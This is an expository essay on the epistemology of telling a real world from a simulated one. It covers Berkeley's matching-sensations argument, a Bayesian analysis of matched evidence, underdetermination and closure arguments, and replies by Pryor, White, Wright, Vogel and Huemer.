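# Telling a real world from a simulated one when the evidence matches

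## Berkeley's argument and the terms needed to assess it

Telling a real world from a simulated one is a problem in epistemology, the study of what people can know and what justifies their beliefs. The problem arises because it seems that something other than the objects around a person could produce exactly the same experiences. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley presented a version of it in section 20 of *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He asks the reader to imagine a mind with no bodies outside it, "affected with the same train of sensations or ideas that you are", in the same order and just as vividly. Berkeley thinks this mind plainly has as much reason to believe in bodies as the reader does, and that this should make a reasonable person suspect whatever arguments they have for bodies outside the mind.

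Philosophers now usually tell the story with a brain in a laboratory or a computer simulation. People who test AI systems face a similar problem in practice, because a system may or may not be able to tell a test from real use.

Berkeley was an idealist, meaning he held that only minds and their ideas exist. He used "idea" to mean anything a mind immediately perceives or imagines, such as a patch of colour or a feeling of warmth. He called his opponents materialists, a word that usually means something different today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, a materialist in his sense is anyone who believes in material things, which would exist even if no mind did. René Descartes and John Locke count as materialists in this sense, although they also believed in immaterial minds.

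The argument from matching sensations was Berkeley's fallback argument against matter. Adams (1987), in *Berkeley and Epistemology*, calls it probably the most popular of his arguments against matter, but points out that Berkeley thought he had already proved matter impossible. Berkeley wrote sections 18 to 20 for readers who found that proof unconvincing.

### Sections 18 to 20

Berkeley argues in section 18 that if we know bodies exist outside the mind, we must know it by sense or by reason. His opponents agreed that the senses supply only sensations, so we would have to use reason to infer from those sensations that bodies exist. But his opponents did not claim that sensations and bodies necessarily go together, and dreams and "phrensies" (bouts of delirium) show that sensations sometimes occur with no corresponding body present. Berkeley reasons that this might always be the case, and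 concludes that bodies are not necessary for producing our sensations.

Dreams support only part of this. Adams remarks that ordinary waking experience is rather different in content from a dream, and Berkeley himself insists in section 30 that the ideas of sense are steadier and more orderly than those of imagination. Disjointed dreams hardly show that a whole coherent life could pass without any bodies existing. Adams still accepts this possibility because Descartes' argument from an all-powerful deceiver supports it and does not depend on dreams.

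The claim about the senses has more opponents today than it had in 1710. Direct realists hold that perception justifies belief in bodies without inference from sensations and without evidence. In reply, Adams imagines telling his wife that there is an aardvark under the dining-room table and being asked why he believes it. Common sense expects him to answer that he sees it, not that he has no reason. His seeing it is therefore his ground for the belief, and anyone may ask whether it is a good ground. Berkeley was pressing that same question, and direct realists have no special way to avoid it.

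Adams mainly objects that section 18 sets the standard too high. Berkeley rejects the inference to bodies because sensations could occur without them, but empirical reasoning never requires that the evidence be impossible if the hypothesis is false. The evidence only has to be less likely in that case. Marks of a certain shape in the ground normally justify a confident belief that a woman in high heels walked there. A chimpanzee in high heels could have made them, or a man working a pair of shoes from a helicopter, but the mere possibility of such improbable explanations does not undermine the inference.

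Berkeley seems to anticipate this. In section 19 he considers the suggestion that bodies are at least probable because they make our sensations easier to explain. He replies that they explain nothing, since the materialists admit they cannot comprehend how body could act on mind. He had grounds for saying this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Locke conceding that motion, as far as we can conceive, produces only motion, so we must attribute pain or the idea of a colour to God's good pleasure. Descartes also had no satisfactory answer when Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed him on how mind and body interact. Berkeley argues that if how sensations arise is equally mysterious with or without bodies, then sensations give us no reason to posit bodies, and a God who made bodies would have made countless useless things.

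Adams considers this the better argument because it addresses the claim that bodies probably exist, not just the claim that they certainly do. It also fits section 72 of the *Principles*, where Berkeley challenges anyone to show a reason for matter even "in the lowest rank of probability". It is a separate question whether bodies explain the pattern of our sensations better than rival explanations do, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

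In section 20, Berkeley then introduces the bodiless mind. Adams finds the rhetorical effect "smashing" but the substance disappointing, because on his reading Berkeley has slipped back to the weak point of section 18, that one could have these sensations without bodies. That seems a little harsh. Section 18 concerns the causes of sensations, while section 20 compares the reasons available to two minds. This is a different and more durable idea, though it still has the weakness Adams identifies.

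### What Berkeley concludes and what a sceptic concludes

A sceptic about the external world holds that we have no justified beliefs about it. Berkeley was not a sceptic, since he says in section 35 of the *Principles* that he does not doubt that the things he sees and touches exist, and that he denies only what philosophers call matter. He thinks an apple is a collection of ideas, made up of a certain colour, taste, smell and shape that regularly come together. He counts the collection as real because its parts come in a regular order that no human will controls.

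He also argues by elimination for where the ideas come from. Ideas are inert, so one idea cannot cause another. Nor does he cause his own ideas of sense, since he cannot choose what he will see when he opens his eyes in daylight. Some other mind must therefore cause them, and their order and regularity convince him that this mind is wise and good. The laws of nature, on his account, are the settled rules by which God produces ideas in us. Berkeley therefore believes that every human being is in the same condition as the bodiless mind of section 20, and that this mind is not being deceived.

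Berkeley and the sceptic disagree about what a table is. The sceptic holds that tables, if there are any, are bodies existing outside all minds, and that nobody has any reason to believe in such bodies. It follows that nobody has reason to believe in tables. Berkeley agrees that there is no reason to believe in such bodies, but denies that tables are bodies of that kind. In sections 86 to 88 he blames scepticism on the view that they are, because if things are distinct from our ideas, no one can ever compare the two. *Berkeley's Argument for Immaterialism*, an essay on the philosopher A. C. Grayling's website, calls him a realist in one sense, because the physical world as he describes it does not depend on any finite mind, or on all of them together.

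A reader can accept the argument in section 20 without believing in God or accepting the theory that apples are collections of ideas. The argument then supports scepticism, contrary to Berkeley's intentions.

### From the same reason to no reason

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A mind could have exactly our sensations although no bodies existed.
2. That mind would have as much reason to believe in bodies as we have.
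3. So we have no reason to believe in bodies.

The third line does not follow, because one mind can have as much reason as the other when both have very good reasons. The bodiless mind's belief is false, but people often hold false beliefs on good grounds. For example, Adams's footprints might appear on two beaches. On one, a woman in high heels left them an hour ago; on the other, the man in the helicopter made them. Two strollers find identical prints, and each concludes that a woman passed by. Both have the same good reason, though one of them is wrong through bad luck.

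The argument needs a further premise to reach its conclusion. Berkeley could require a reason to guarantee the truth of what it supports, which is roughly the standard of section 18, but then neither the strollers nor anyone else who makes an ordinary inference from traces to causes has a reason. He could argue on other grounds that the bodiless mind's reasons are worthless, as he tries to do in section 19. Modern sceptics tend to appeal to the underdetermination principle, that evidence cannot justify a belief unless it favours that belief over every incompatible rival, but this principle also needs a defence.

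Berkeley's wording in section 20 is milder than line 3. He says only that we should suspect the strength of our arguments for the existence of bodies. Some suspicion is fair, since the bodiless case shows that those arguments can mislead. How much is fair depends on how probable that case is, which we can't determine just from its being possible.

### Demon, vat and computer

Descartes had described a similar case about seventy years earlier. In the first part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he asks how he knows that an all-powerful God has not made him perceive an earth, a sky and objects that take up space when none of them exist. He then replaces God with an equally powerful, malicious demon bent on deceiving him. Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a human brain alive in a vat of fluid and sends it the electrical signals a body would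 send. In the latest version, a computer calculates how an environment would look and feel and supplies those experiences. In some variants, it also runs the mind.

The stories differ in which beliefs about the world remain true. A brain in a vat that believes in a physical world is right that one exists, because the vat and the computer are physical objects. Descartes' demon needs no physical world, and Berkeley's God deceives nobody. We can set these differences aside when asking about evidence, because every version changes the source of the experiences but keeps the experiences the same.

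The *real-world hypothesis* is the claim that the objects an agent seems to experience cause those experiences in the ordinary way. The *simulation hypothesis* is the claim that a computer or other device produces the experiences in place of those objects. A demon plays the same role in the argument, though it is not exactly a device. An agent has *matched evidence* when everything it experiences is the same whichever hypothesis is true.

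### Two senses of matching

Berkeley's phrase "train of sensations" describes a record of what a mind has undergone. Two such records can match up to today only because of what the person has happened to examine. If a man has only ever walked along the main street of a film set, his evidence so far matches what he would have in a real town, because the housefronts look the same. But there is nothing behind the doors, so the match will end when he opens one. If the builders had furnished every house, or could furnish any house just before he entered, his evidence would match no matter what he did.

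The stronger condition is that, for every history of experience and every action the agent might take next, each possible next experience has the same probability under both hypotheses. The weaker condition concerns only the history that has occurred and the actions the agent has taken. An agent whose evidence matches in the weaker sense may have a decisive test available that it has not tried. If the evidence matches in the stronger sense, no such test exists, even for a cleverer agent in the same position.

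Section 20 does not make clear which of the two Berkeley means, but his God supplies the stronger kind. In section 59 Berkeley says that experience lets us predict what ideas would follow a long train of actions, and judge what we would have perceived in very different circumstances. Likewise, he takes the claim that the earth moves to mean that an observer at a suitable distance from the earth and the sun would see it moving among the planets. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that Berkeley's God could make a watch run with nothing inside it, but because he keeps to the laws of nature, anyone who opens a working watch will find a suitable mechanism.

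### Bayes' rule and matched evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. In the form that Adams uses, with background information left out to save space, it reads

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

Here P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis h before taking the evidence e into account. P(e | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of e if h is true. P(e) is the overall probability of e, and P(h | e) is the *posterior*, the probability of h after taking e into account.

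For two competing hypotheses it is easier to work with odds. Write the rule once for each hypothesis and divide the first equation by the second. P(e) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)],

or in words: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a woman wakes to find the road outside her house wet. Either it rained in the night or the street-cleaning lorry came by, and from the forecast and the lorry's timetable she puts the odds of rain against lorry at 1 to 3. Both would have wet the road, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3. Then she notices her car's roof is wet. Rain would do that nine times in ten and the lorry one time in ten, so the ratio is 9 and the odds become 9 to 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of rain. If those are the only two possibilities, the probability of rain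 has gone from 25% to 75%.

Matched evidence is all wet road. Let R be the real-world hypothesis and S a simulation hypothesis that fits the agent's experience exactly, and let the experiences come one at a time. After n of them,

posterior odds of R to S = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each r is the probability of that experience under R, given all the earlier ones, divided by its probability under S, given the same earlier ones. The agent's own actions add nothing, because it chooses them on the strength of what it has experienced, and that is the same either way. If the evidence matches, every r is 1, and so is any product of them. An agent that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real world is still at 1,000 to 1 after fifty years of looking about. One that starts at even odds stays at even odds.

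The two senses of matching give different results for future factors. If the evidence has matched only so far, the factors up to today are 1, but later ones may not be. If it would match whatever the agent did, including any experiment, all future factors are 1 too. The result also depends on how closely S fits the agent's experiences. The vaguer hypothesis that some computer produces those experiences does not specify what they will be, so its ratio need not be 1.

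The rule leaves the odds between the real-world hypothesis and its exact simulated match where they began, whether or not they were even. Experience can still make the real-world hypothesis more probable. Suppose that hypothesis has a prior of 20% and its simulated match has 10%. The other 70% goes to hypotheses on which experience would most likely be a jumble, with a one in ten chance of being as orderly as ours. After a lifetime of orderly experience, the probabilities are about 54%, 27% and 19%. The real-world and simulation hypotheses have both become much more probable, but the odds between them are still 2 to 1.

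Adams reaches the same result by comparing Berkeley's view with two rivals. The first rival is that bodies cause our sensations directly. The second, a view of the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, is that bodies exist but serve only as occasions on which God causes our sensations. Berkeley's view is that God causes them and no bodies exist. Each hypothesis is a claim about what causes the sensations we actually have, so each makes those sensations certain, and all the likelihoods are 1. If one of the three is more probable than the others, its prior must be higher. Our sensations are all the empirical evidence there is on the matter, so the priors cannot rest on further empirical evidence and must come from judging how plausible each hypothesis is in itself.

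In these terms, Berkeley claims in section 20 that the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence favours neither God acting alone nor the existence of bodies. His remark in section 19 that bodies would be useless creations is best understood as an argument about priors, and a materialist may dispute it with another argument about priors.

Adams mentions that experience might still affect our priors, because having an experience can change how plausible a hypothesis seems as well as add to our evidence. He thinks this change is often reasonable. For example, seeing an aardvark in the dining room makes hallucination seem less likely than it did in the abstract. A lifetime of perception may likewise properly incline us to give bodies a higher prior, though Adams does not find this a very powerful argument for bodies. A further difficulty is that the bodiless mind in Berkeley's case has had the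 same lifetime of perception and would feel the same inclination.

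## The step from equal evidence to no reason for preference

Modern sceptics use the underdetermination principle to get from equal reason to no reason. Boult (2013), in *Epistemic Principles and Sceptical Arguments*, follows the philosopher Anthony Brueckner and states it for any person S and any claims p and q. In slightly simplified wording:

Suppose a person knows that p and q cannot both be true. If their evidence for p does not favour p over q, then that evidence does not justify them in believing p.

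Evidence favours p over q if it makes p more reasonable to believe than q. Boult borrows an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a man wakes in a cinema after a drunken sleep, in a town with two cinemas, the Odeon and the Multiplex. His hazy memories of the evening fit both equally well, so they can't justify believing he is in the Odeon.

The sceptic can now argue as follows:

1. If I were a handless brain in a vat, stimulated in the right way, I would have exactly the experiences I have now.
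2. So my evidence does not favour my having hands over my being such a brain.
3. If my evidence does not favour a belief over a claim that I know to be incompatible with it, my evidence does not justify the belief.
4. So my evidence does not justify my belief that I have hands.
5. Nothing except my evidence could justify that belief.
6. So I am not justified in believing that I have hands.

Whether line 2 follows from line 1 depends on what "favour" means. If it means that the likelihoods differ, line 2 follows, but line 3 becomes implausible. Adams's footprints are good evidence of a woman, although a chimpanzee in high heels would have left the same ones. If "favour" means that one claim is better supported overall, priors included, line 3 is very plausible, but line 2 no longer follows. Someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of having hands keeps those odds when the evidence matches.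 Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, states the principle in this second way, asking for reasons that favour a belief "on balance". So the sceptic also has to show that the priors give no preference, which matched evidence alone doesn't establish.

In the main replies, philosophers deny different lines. Some accept line 1 but deny line 2, because they think a person who sees a hand has better evidence than a brain in a vat, even if neither can tell. Others deny line 2 because they think the real-world hypothesis is more probable from the start or explains experience better. James Pryor also ends up denying line 2, for a different reason, and Crispin Wright denies line 5.

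Relevant alternatives theorists, such as Fred Dretske, reject line 3. They say that evidence has to favour a belief only over alternatives that could easily be true in one's circumstances. In Echeverri's example, someone who believes an animal is a zebra, in a place where crocodiles are common, needs evidence that it isn't a crocodile. The stripes and fur provide it. She needs no evidence against being a brain in a vat unless scientists nearby are putting brains in vats. Barry Stroud objects that a demand can be unreasonable to make in conversation even though the principle behind it is true, just as a true remark can be rude. The view also raises a difficulty for anyone seriously in doubt, because whether the vat is a relevant alternative depends on what her surroundings are like, and that is what she wants to find out.

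### Closure and the dispute over which argument is more basic

Many discussions of scepticism start from a different principle, closure. If I know p, and competently deduce q from p while still knowing p, then I know q. In Boult's example, a detective knows that the butler was in the garden at the time of the crime, deduces that he was not in the kitchen, and so knows that too. The sceptic argues that if I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a handless brain in a vat. Since I can't know that, the sceptic concludes that I don't know that I have hands.

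Dretske and Robert Nozick answered by rejecting closure. Nozick held that knowing something requires that I would not believe it if it were false. If I had lost my hands in an accident, I would have noticed, so I can know that I have hands. If I were a brain in a vat, I would still believe that I wasn't, so I can't know that I am not one, even though that follows from something I do know. Nozick's condition explains why the sceptic's premise about the vat seems true, but Boult points out that a sceptic can't use this explanation, because the condition makes closure fail in this case and the sceptic needs closure for the other premise.

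Brueckner argued in 1994 that the premise about the vat is plausible because of underdetermination. I seem unable to know that I am not a brain in a vat because my evidence would be the same if I were one. A sceptic who relies on this sameness of evidence can use the argument in lines 1 to 6 to reach the same conclusion without closure. Brueckner concluded that the underdetermination argument is more basic, since refuting it would also refute the closure argument, but not vice versa.

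To show that Nozick's explanation was wrong, Brueckner imagined a vat whose nutrients make the brain suspend judgement about whatever its experiences suggest. That brain would not falsely believe that it was outside a vat, but Brueckner thought I still don't know that I am not that brain. Boult rejects the example because I can tell that I am not suspending judgement. He still defends Brueckner, arguing that my evidence would be the same if I were in an ordinary vat, which is why I would go on believing that I wasn't in one. Nozick's explanation therefore depends on Brueckner's.

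Stewart Cohen replied in 1998 with a different principle: if the truth of p would explain S's evidence, that evidence does not justify S in believing that p is false. The vat hypothesis would explain my experience of hands, so that experience can't justify me in rejecting it. Boult answers with a dilemma. If "explain" has its usual meaning, people will ask whether the vat hypothesis is a good explanation, and it doesn't seem like one to most of them. If it means only that the experiences would follow from the hypothesis, Cohen has just restated the underdetermination principle. I don't think the second objection is quite right. Read that way, Cohen's principle still concerns one hypothesis and the evidence it predicts, without comparing rivals, and a version of it is a theorem of probability, which Roger White later used against Pryor.

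The dispute has continued. Briesen (2010), in *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism*, denies that underdetermination makes the closure argument superfluous. Dodd (2012), in *Evidentialism and skeptical arguments*, prefers the closure argument because its key premise is weaker and therefore harder to deny. Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, treats the two as logically distinct problems. The underdetermination argument fits Berkeley's question better because section 20 of the *Principles* compares two minds' reasons and does not depend on deduction.

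Brueckner also claimed that both arguments rest on infallibilism, the view that evidence justifies a belief only if it guarantees that the belief is true. Briesen denies this. If Brueckner were right, the arguments would be easy to reject, since most philosophers reject infallibilism. Maitzen (2014), in *How not to Argue from Science to Skepticism*, makes a related charge. A trail in a cloud chamber confirms the presence of an electron only if we assume that nobody scratched the glass, spoiled the photographic plate and so on. In the same way, he argues, my experience confirms that I have hands only if I assume that I am not a brain in a vat. Maitzen thinks that experience does confirm common sense if the sceptic grants this assumption, and that a sceptic who says it doesn't confirm common sense at all is only relying on infallibilism again.

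This leaves out the possibility that orderly experience makes both the real-world hypothesis and its simulated match more probable, and hypotheses that predict a jumble less probable. That can happen without anyone assuming that the simulation hypothesis is false. A sceptic can therefore accept that experience gives common sense some support, deny that evidence must guarantee truth, and still ask what reason we have to believe that we have hands rather than that we are brains in vats.

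### Pryor on immediate justification

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, grants that all our experiences could be false and that we can't prove otherwise from premises a sceptic would accept. He wants to explain, to our own satisfaction, how perception can still justify beliefs. He thinks the sceptic's best argument depends on the order in which we get our justifications. Suppose a detective blames the butler partly because the murderer was left-handed. The detective can't then use the butler's guilt and left-handedness as evidence that the murderer was left-handed. He needs a reason to believe this that doesn't presuppose the butler's guilt. Pryor calls such a reason antecedent justification.

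The sceptic makes the same demand about perception. Before an experience can justify me in believing there is a hand, I must have antecedent justification for believing no demon is deceiving me. But my reasons for believing no demon is deceiving me come partly from perception, so I can't have either justification. Pryor grants, at least for the sake of argument, that these reasons come partly from perception, but he rejects the demand for antecedent justification.

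His own view, which he calls dogmatism, is that an experience as of a hand gives me immediate justification for believing that there is a hand. "Immediate" means that it doesn't rest on my justification for believing anything else, including that my senses are reliable. This justification need not be certain, but I have it unless further evidence defeats it. For example, a ticker tape might run across the bottom of my visual field with the message that I am a brain in a vat. I would then have to find some independent way to rule that out.

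Pryor claims this only for some of the beliefs we form by looking. A driver who sees his gauge read "E" also needs to know about gauges to be justified in believing that he is out of petrol, but a walker who seems to see a light ahead needs nothing more to be justified in believing that there is one. If you asked someone what justifies her belief that she has hands, she would probably say that she can see them, and Pryor thinks we should accept this answer unless there is a good objection. He also distinguishes being justified in a belief from being able to defend it in an argument. He quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a child who has a good character but couldn't defend it against attack.

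On this view, both hypotheses predict the experience, but it favours the hand over the vat because it presents a hand and not a vat. Pryor also believes, without arguing for it, that we would have this justification however unreliable our experiences were. He can therefore agree with Berkeley that the bodiless mind has as much reason as we have, and add that the reason is a good one. A sceptic will ask why it matters what an experience presents, since the vat hypothesis predicts an experience that presents a hand.

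### White's objection

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) argues that an appearance can't justify a belief unless we have independent justification for rejecting the deceptive alternatives. One of his three lines of objection uses probability. The teaching handout *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) illustrates it with a card game. While Jack sleeps, experimenters draw one of three cards at random and follow its instructions. He wakes with his arms under the sheets, then lifts them and sees what look like hands.

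| Card | What the experimenters do | Probability before he looks | Probability after he looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Replace his hands with perfect fakes | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | Leave his hands alone | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | Remove his hands and leave stumps | 1/3 | 0 |

Seeing what look like hands raises the probability that Jack has hands from 1/3 to 1/2, but it lowers the probability that he does *not* have fake hands from 2/3 to 1/2. If he is now justified in believing that he doesn't have fake hands, his justification can't come from how his hands look, because that counted against the belief.

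Pryor has an answer to this particular case. Jack knows about the cards, and that is ordinary evidence of the kind that undermines perceptual justification. The problem doesn't depend on the cards, however. Let D be any deception hypothesis that entails the experience e. Then P(e | D) = 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(D | e) = P(D) / P(e).

If a hypothesis D entails an experience e, then e can't make D less probable, because P(D | e) = P(D)/P(e) and P(e) can't be greater than 1. The experience makes D more probable unless e was already certain or D had a probability of zero.

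Suppose a woman with no reason to suspect deception is, before she looks, 90% confident that she has hands, 1% confident that she has perfect fakes, and 9% confident that she has no hands in a way she would notice. Seeing hands rules out the last possibility, which leaves her 98.9% confident that she has hands and 1.1% confident that she has fakes. She is now more confident that she has hands and very slightly less confident that she isn't being fooled. Her confidence that she has hands can never exceed her earlier confidence that she isn't being fooled, which was 99%. If she had started with 50% for fakes, 45% for hands and 5% for a noticeable loss, the same experience would have left her only about 47% confident that she has hands. How confident she should be after looking therefore depends heavily on what she was entitled to think about deception beforehand.

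One of several dogmatist replies draws on Pryor's view that having the experience justifies the belief, and that I need not notice the experience and reason from it. A dogmatist can therefore object that White is wrong to update on the proposition that it looks to me as if there is a hand. This doesn't seem to help much, because anyone who looks at her hands can also notice how they look, and it would be odd if noticing this took away the confidence that the experience had just given her.

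A better answer is that perhaps the woman needs a high prior against deception, as the calculation implies, but her justification for believing that she has hands doesn't rest on that prior. The calculation doesn't show what her justification rests on. Dogmatism about hands is still tenable in this form, but it can no longer be used to answer the sceptic, who can now ask what justifies the high prior.

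Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, reply by appealing to uncertainty about logic. In standard probability theory, the probabilities of D and not-D add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Probability theories built on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every claim is either true or false, allow the sum to be less than 1. An experience can then raise the probability of not-D without lowering that of D. This reply is consistent, but it is complicated for a defense of the simple view that people can just see their hands. It also leaves the probability of D unchanged, so a person who took the vat hypothesis seriously before the experience must still do so afterward.

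### Wright on trusting without evidence

Wright agrees with White that perception needs prior support to justify a belief. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright (2007) contrasts Pryor's view with the "conservative" one, on which an experience as of a hand supports the belief in a hand only given some background presuppositions. One of these is that there is a material world to perceive. We could hardly get evidence for that by looking, since looking would presuppose it. Wright suggests that we may have a "rational but non-evidential warrant" for accepting such presuppositions, which he calls an entitlement. Given this entitlement, the experience can justify the belief in a hand in the usual way.

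Echeverri connects Wright's 2004 paper on entitlement with the idea that it is rational to disregard sceptical hypotheses because doing so gives us the best chance of reaching our epistemic goals, such as having more true beliefs than false ones. We learn a great deal by trusting our senses if they are trustworthy, but we learn nothing by refusing to trust them, whether they are trustworthy or not.

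That is a reason to rely on the presupposition, but it doesn't make the presupposition any more likely to be true. For example, a man upstairs in a burning house with only one staircase has an excellent reason to run down it, but no more reason than before to think it will hold.

The argument also needs an assumption about how bad false beliefs are compared with how good true ones are. Someone in a vat who trusts her senses ends up with many false beliefs that she would have avoided by suspending judgement. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, trusting her senses is better than suspending judgement only if the real-world hypothesis is more than 50% likely. If a false belief is twice as bad, the hypothesis has to be more than two-thirds likely. So the argument depends on how likely the real-world hypothesis is, and an entitlement was supposed to let us do without evidence for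 that likelihood.

It is even less clear why we should be entitled to trust the real-world hypothesis in particular. Someone who believed she lived in a perfectly matched simulation could predict her experiences just as well, and if she was right she would learn a great deal about how the simulation behaved. The need to get inquiry started gives her a reason to trust that experience is orderly, but experience is orderly under both hypotheses. Echeverri mentions a more general worry, that it is hard to see how anyone could have reasons about a specific matter of fact, such as whether I am a brain in a vat, without drawing on experience.

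Wright could say that he promised only a warrant for *acceptance*, which may be enough for doing science or getting dressed. But that warrant doesn't determine how confident we should be that the world is real, and White's calculation shows that this confidence limits how confident we can be that we have hands.

### Vogel on dismissing sceptical hypotheses

A blunter reply is to reject sceptical hypotheses simply because they are sceptical. Jonathan Vogel considers this "dismissive response" in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities* (1993) and finds it in several philosophers, including John Pollock, who held that when something looks red to someone, that person has a defeasible reason to believe it is red. Pryor's dogmatism, published seven years after Vogel's paper, is very similar.

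Vogel first argues that it is hard to state such a principle at the right strength. In one example, Duke took a pill from one of two bottles, but can't remember which bottle. One contained aspirin and the other LSD, which would certainly make him hallucinate. He now seems to see a rabbit. If the appearance justifies him in believing that there is a rabbit, he can conclude that he isn't hallucinating it and therefore took the aspirin, although he has no real evidence about which pill he took. Pollock could say that Duke's memory of the two bottles undermines the appearance. Vogel replies that the principle then applies only when everything seems normal, and in normal conditions we already have ordinary inductive reasons to think that we aren't hallucinating. The principle is then needed only to rule out the possibility that *all* our experience is deceptive.

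A rule against total deception doesn't do that well either. Frank lives what seems an ordinary life until he wakes up as a strange creature in a laboratory. He gets used to this, then seems to wake up again somewhere else, and so on. The rule would have him trust his latest surroundings over the hypothesis that none of his experience has ever been accurate. Vogel thinks that, given Frank's history, it may be more reasonable for him to suspend judgement.

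His best objection uses the Ghent Altarpiece, which scholars attribute either to Jan van Eyck alone or to Jan and his brother Hubert. Suppose the evidence slightly favours Jan alone. Sam, an art historian looking at the altarpiece, considers whether he is a brain in a vat receiving signals that make him seem to see a painting. If he needs a special rule to reject the vat hypothesis, it must be as good by ordinary standards as the hypothesis that Jan worked alone, since otherwise he could reject it without the rule. But Jan's sole authorship is a better hypothesis than joint authorship. So, by ordinary standards, it would be more reasonable for Sam to believe that he is a brain in a vat than that two brothers painted the altarpiece.

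A dismisser might reply that the vat hypothesis ties with Jan's sole authorship only in predicting what Sam sees, and that it starts from a much lower prior. The lower prior avoids the absurd result, but it also makes the special rule unnecessary. The example is a weaker objection to a sceptic, who already thinks that Sam has no reason to believe in the altarpiece and so can accept that the theory of two painters ranks below the vat hypothesis.

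## Whether experience can count against a simulation

Anyone who dismisses the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis because of its low prior probability has to explain why the prior should be low. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, offers an explanation and also argues that everyday experience can count heavily against the hypothesis. He accepts that it has some small probability but thinks it explains our experience very badly.

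Huemer's argument depends on separating two hypotheses. The broad vat hypothesis is that scientists with a computer are feeding my brain experiences of some kind. The narrow vat hypothesis adds that these are like the experiences of a normal human life. Sceptics usually claim that the vat hypothesis predicts exactly what we experience, and that we have no reason, before experience, to reject it. Huemer replies that the broad hypothesis does not predict exactly what we experience, and that we do have a reason, before experience, to reject the narrow one.

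### What the broad hypothesis predicts

Suppose a program gives each pixel on a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel screen a random colour out of 16.7 million. The number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits, and some of those pictures look like the Eiffel Tower. But the 200 that Huemer generated all looked alike, rather like the static on an untuned television, so he printed only one. He has no doubt that you could watch the screen for the rest of your life and see nothing else.

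Huemer thinks the same point applies to human experience as to a screen. Nearly all the sequences of sensations that a mind could have would be meaningless to it. The broad hypothesis gives no reason to expect one sequence more than another, so he applies the *principle of indifference*, which assigns the same probability to each of several possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The chance that a brain in a vat would have coherent experiences is then practically zero.

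A sceptic will object that scientists don't pick experiences at random. Huemer agrees, and in the end he prefers to apply the principle to what the operators and their equipment might be like. The operators might want to give the brain pleasure, the sensation of purple, or an artistic, funny or morally improving experience. He finds many of these aims more sensible than copying a dull life in the early twenty-first century. Their computer might break down, cause noticeable delays, or have nothing to show when the brain reaches an unfinished part of the virtual world. Their program would also have to run without a visible bug, despite being vastly more complicated than any we know. Huemer gives no figure, but concludes that only a tiny share of possible operators would produce experiences like ours.

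The real-world hypothesis is vague too. It doesn't imply that I will be a human rather than an octopus, or that I will live on Earth rather than Mars, so the details of my life are very improbable on that hypothesis as well. Huemer therefore compares the two hypotheses only on broad features of experience, such as that we seem to perceive lasting objects and never notice delays or bugs. Even these don't follow from accurate perception alone, because a chaotic world would look like static even if we perceived it accurately. He also has to assume that the real world contains lasting objects that obey laws. He considers this fair because the vat hypothesis also requires lasting objects that behave lawfully, namely the brain, the vat and the computer.

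### The narrow hypothesis and its price

Let R be the real-world hypothesis, B the broad vat hypothesis, and C the claim that experience is coherent in this broad sense. Suppose R and B start out equally probable. Suppose also, with invented figures, that P(C | R) is 0.5 and P(C | B) is one in a million. After coherent experience,

odds of R to B = 1 × 0.5 / 0.000001 = 500,000 to 1.

A sceptic may complain that she never had B in mind. She meant the narrow hypothesis N, which is B and C together. N makes coherent experience certain, so it predicts it twice as well as R does. But

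P(N) = P(B) × P(C | B),

which is a millionth of P(B). Before any experience, then, R is a million times as probable as N. N's better prediction halves that advantage, and the odds are again 500,000 to 1. The factor has moved from the likelihood to the prior.

The same thing happens with any added assumption. If we add an assumption A to a hypothesis B, the prior of "B and A" times its likelihood on evidence E is the probability that B, A and E are all true. This can't be greater than the probability that B and E are true. So the added assumption can raise the likelihood, but it lowers the prior by at least as large a factor.

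The economist Bryan Caplan pressed Huemer on this in a blog discussion of Huemer's book *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*. Caplan asked why we couldn't compare the real-world theory with a theory on which someone is simulating the real world. Huemer gave the answer above, that the added assumption lowers the prior. Caplan agreed that the prior must be *lower*, but asked why it must be *low*, since in fiction the main use of a brain in a vat is to simulate reality. He thought everything depended on the real-world story having a high prior compared with all the alternatives. Huemer again distinguished a generic vat hypothesis from a more specific one, but that distinction doesn't determine how much of the generic hypothesis's probability the specific one should get.

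The numbers depend heavily on the answer to Caplan's question. Suppose six in ten possible operators want a realistic world and half of those have the means to make one. If nobody else produces coherent experience, P(C | B) is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the odds in favour of the real world are 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7 to 1. To bring P(C | B) back to one in a million, we could suppose that one operator in a thousand wants a realistic world and one in a thousand of those can make it. Huemer's argument is valid with either set of figures, but with the first it gives us hardly any reason to prefer the real world.

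His list of aims also supports his argument less than it seems to. A simulation meant to be funny or to teach virtue would need recognisable people and objects, so most of these operators would produce coherent experience, though it would be funnier or more edifying than ours. If the evidence includes how ordinary our lives are, the real-world hypothesis has to predict that too. It may well do so better than a hypothesis about entertainers, but it's hard to see how it could do so by a factor anywhere near a million.

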